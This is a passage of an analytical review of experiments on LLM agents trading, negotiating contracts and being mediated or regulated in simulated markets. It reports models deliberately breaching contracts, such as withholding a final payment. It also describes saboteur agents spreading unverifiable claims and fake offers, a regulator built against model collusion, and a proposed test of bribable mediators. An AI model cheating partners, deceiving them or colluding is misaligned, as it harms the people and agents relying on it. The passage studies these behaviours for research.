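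The number of trades doesn't explain the ranking either. There were 12,563 trades under communication alone, 8,330 under mediation and 2,717 under contracts. Ng and Shen associate more trade with higher utility, but communication alone scored lower than mediation despite having far more trades. The 18 traders' combined utility per trade was about 1.7 under communication alone, 3.4 under mediation and 7.5 under contracts. Swapping one unit for one unit is worth at most 4 to a pair, so trades under contracts must usually have involved more units.

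Larger trades might also help explain why traders breached 21% of the contracts that came due. The penalty was 6 whatever the size of the deal. A trader that held back three units could swap them elsewhere for goods worth 9 to it, so it could pay the penalty and still profit.

The simulation's own software ran the mediator, so unlike a real one, it charged nothing and could not take bribes. Traders used it for about 58% of their trades, or roughly 4,800. Together, the 18 traders earned about 6,250 more with the mediator than with communication alone. A fee of about 1.3 per mediated trade would have wiped out that gain, even if traders had kept delegating just as often. The mediator also didn't have to judge quality, since every unit of a good was identical. Judging the market analysis would have been much harder.

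The regulator was free and incorruptible too. Ng and Shen adapted it from a design that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) proposed to stop language models from colluding in markets. It watches for four warning signs, such as cheating in more than 40% of recent trades. A trader that keeps triggering them gets a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, and finally a suspension of three rounds. Victims don't have to complain, and traders don't pay to punish anyone. The traders' utility stayed almost level as the cheats arrived, and it was spread more evenly than under the mediator. But two of the warning signs are low production and few completed trades, and an honest trader that can't find partners could trigger either.

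Ng and Shen wrote six versions of the saboteurs' instructions to find an attack that would break the market under mediation. In the most damaging version, the saboteurs cited a real trade and added a claim about motives that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best terms for someone else. They also sent hundreds of tempting offers that they never meant to honour. They could turn traders against one another this way, but they had no way to influence the mediator. Trades between the original traders in rounds 51 to 100 fell from 1,912 to 1,367, and their utility over the whole run fell by 13%. The fall in utility is no larger than the unexplained rise with the first saboteurs, but the drop in trades suggests the attack had some effect.

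### Contracts enforced by a program or read by a model

Wyse and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing a contract in CT-Bench, a game where players make promises early that fall due later. Two players cross a board of 16 coloured squares from one corner to the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player must pay a chip of the same colour. Each player has two green chips, and the rest of their chips are red for one player and blue for the other. A player that reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left. Otherwise, it scores nothing. The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing stops them from breaking these promises.

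Before the game starts, the players can also negotiate a contract. In one version, a judge model turns their agreement into a list of squares and records who will pay for each. Once both players accept the list, a program makes the payments automatically. In the other version, which has no list, the judge model rereads the whole negotiation before every move and decides whether the agreement covers that move.

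On 20 of the 80 boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. Six models played, mostly against copies of themselves. On average across the models, both players finished in 79% of games with program-enforced contracts, 61% with no contract, and 46% with natural-language contracts, which the judge model had to interpret.

Wyse and colleagues blame the players for trading too little, although mistakes by the judge would seem the most likely cause. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game. Together, the players needed four chips from each other, so a typical contract left them 1.4 short, which they had to cover with further promises. They agreed on 1.4 such promises per game with program-enforced contracts, but only 0.7 with natural-language contracts. When a model declined to trade, it cited the existing contract in 94% of cases under natural-language contracts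 and 74% under program-enforced ones. With natural-language contracts, the models apparently assumed that the conversation had settled everything. The list of squares in a program-enforced contract may have made it easier to see what was missing.

The evidence that the judge was not at fault is less complete. The judge approved 1,155 moves under natural-language contracts, and only three of those approvals were wrong. That count excludes valid moves that the judge refused, and a wrong refusal could do more harm than a wrong approval because it could leave a player stranded. Some indirect evidence suggests that refusals weren't the main problem. In another version of the game, where players swap chips immediately, they made about as many moves under natural-language contracts as under program-enforced ones. Frequent wrong refusals would have reduced the number of moves under natural-language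 contracts. The judge model, Qwen-3-235B, was also one of the six player models, so in some games it played both sides and judged the contract between them.

Contracts helped less when the players could swap chips immediately. Across all the boards, with immediate swaps, program-enforced contracts raised the share of games in which both players finished from 65% to 71%, while the share rose from 60% to 79% when players had to rely on promises. This fits the theory, since a player that receives its chip at once has less need for an enforced promise.

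The value of enforcement also depended on the other player. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the boards where each player needs the other. The maximum joint score was 140.

| First player and second player | Joint score without a contract | Joint score with a program-enforced contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 130 | 120 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 134 | 120 |
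| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 8 | 101 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 55 | 114 |

Without a contract, Haiku 4.5 kept all its promises to GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 kept about three quarters of its own. This pair did slightly worse with a contract. Qwen-3-30B kept only 6 of its 133 promises, and enforcement made a very large difference to its games. Qwen-3-30B also benefited, and when it moved first, its score rose from about 52 to 65 once it could no longer break its promises.

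The models negotiated poorly even with enforcement. On 40 boards, the stronger player could finish alone while the weaker one needed help. Program-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% on average but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In theory, the stronger player could have asked for something in return for its help and left both better off than if they hadn't dealt with each other. This happened in none of the games without a contract and only 6% of those with a program-enforced one.

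### Keeping a contract when nobody enforces it

Sajja and colleagues studied catering contracts that had no enforcer. In their eleven-week simulation, ContractSim, the customer pays one week and the caterer delivers the next, while ingredient prices and losses vary at random. To test contract-keeping separately from negotiation, they gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol ready-made contracts. In the main comparison, the model's partner was a program that kept the contract until the model broke it, then stopped dealing with it.

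The models differed widely in how often they broke the contract first, from 16% of games for Gemini 3.6 Flash as the caterer to 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer. Even GPT-5.6 Sol met its obligations on 83% of its turns. In a simple case of the known-last-round problem, it typically paid until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last payment, when it had no later delivery to lose. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' breaches as deliberate.

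Agents gained fairly little by cheating. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol ended with an average of 366, compared with 344 for a program that kept the contract. As a caterer, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in 42% of games and earned 54 instead of 49.

Repeat business could easily outweigh gains of this size. For trigger strategies to sustain cooperation, δ must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the payoff from cheating minus the payoff after a breakdown. In the trade example, this is 1/(3 − 1), or 1/2. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 22 by cheating, and a customer that makes no deal keeps its budget of 200, so the threshold is about 22/(366 − 200), or 0.13. Even a rather impatient customer would make the last payment if it expected the same caterer to offer another contract like this one.

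The models were also fairly good at protecting themselves. When their partner was a program that never performed, they stopped performing in about 90% or more of the relevant games. Some were slow to react: Claude Opus 5, as a caterer, lost about 20 on ingredients before it stopped, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

Sajja and colleagues then added a sentence to the models' instructions. In one version, they told the models to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally. In another, they told the models that the game was repeated and that they might lose later contracts with the same partner if they breached. With instructions like these, the breach rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1%.

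The second sentence, which Sajja and colleagues call an institutional incentive, changed only the text given to the model. No later contract depended on the model's conduct, and nobody punished a breach. The fall in breaches therefore measures how readily the models follow an instruction or act on a warning. A trading partner couldn't rely on this effect, because it normally can't see another agent's instructions or stop the operator from deleting the sentence.

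The operator would also have a reason to delete it. With both sentences, customers' utility fell towards the level of the program that kept the contract, so they lost most of what they had gained by cheating. Caterers ended well below that level, which suggests that they kept the contract inefficiently. An actual penalty would remove the operator's profit from breach, but it wouldn't improve the caterers' planning.

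An honest enforcer that applied contracts exactly as written would also hold agents to ones they should never have signed, making the weaker negotiator's losses more certain. When the models negotiated their own catering contracts, they reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts, but 15% of the contracts left somebody worse off than no deal. Without prompting, the models didn't add clauses for contingencies such as lost ingredients, even when supplies were very unpredictable.

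### Enforcers that cannot cheat

Almost every enforcer in these experiments was honest because the researchers had built it that way.

| Experiment | Who enforces | Fee | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoopEval, mediation and contracts | The game's software | None | None |
| Marketplace, mediator | The simulation's software | None | None |
| CT-Bench, program-enforced | A program, after a judge model lists the terms | None | A wrong list, if both players accept it |
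| CT-Bench, natural-language | A judge model | None | Wrong approvals and refusals |
| ContractSim | Nobody, but the partner stops dealing after a breach | None | None in recognising a breach |

The judge model in CT-Bench could make mistakes, and it may have made some of the same ones as the players. But it earned no fees, had no future cases to lose and couldn't accept payment from either side. The mediator in the marketplace simulation kept functioning during every attack because the saboteurs had nothing to offer it.

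These experiments therefore measure the value of enforcement, but not how much of that value depends on the enforcer's independence. In CoopEval, an honest mediator raised the agents' share of the possible gain from 0.07 to 0.70. A mediator that sold its decisions, like the enforcer that sold acquittals in the trade example, might undo some or all of that increase.

Researchers could test this by using a language model as the mediator, paying it a fee for each case and letting the traders message it privately. They could have one operator's agents supply a quarter of the cases in some runs and half in others, and compare mediators chosen by the traders with mediators assigned at random. They could also instruct the saboteurs to offer the mediator a bribe. Duflo and colleagues needed two years to make a similar comparison with human auditors, but researchers could repeat it many times in a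 simulated market. Repeating it with different models would also show whether a mediator favours traders that run on its own model.
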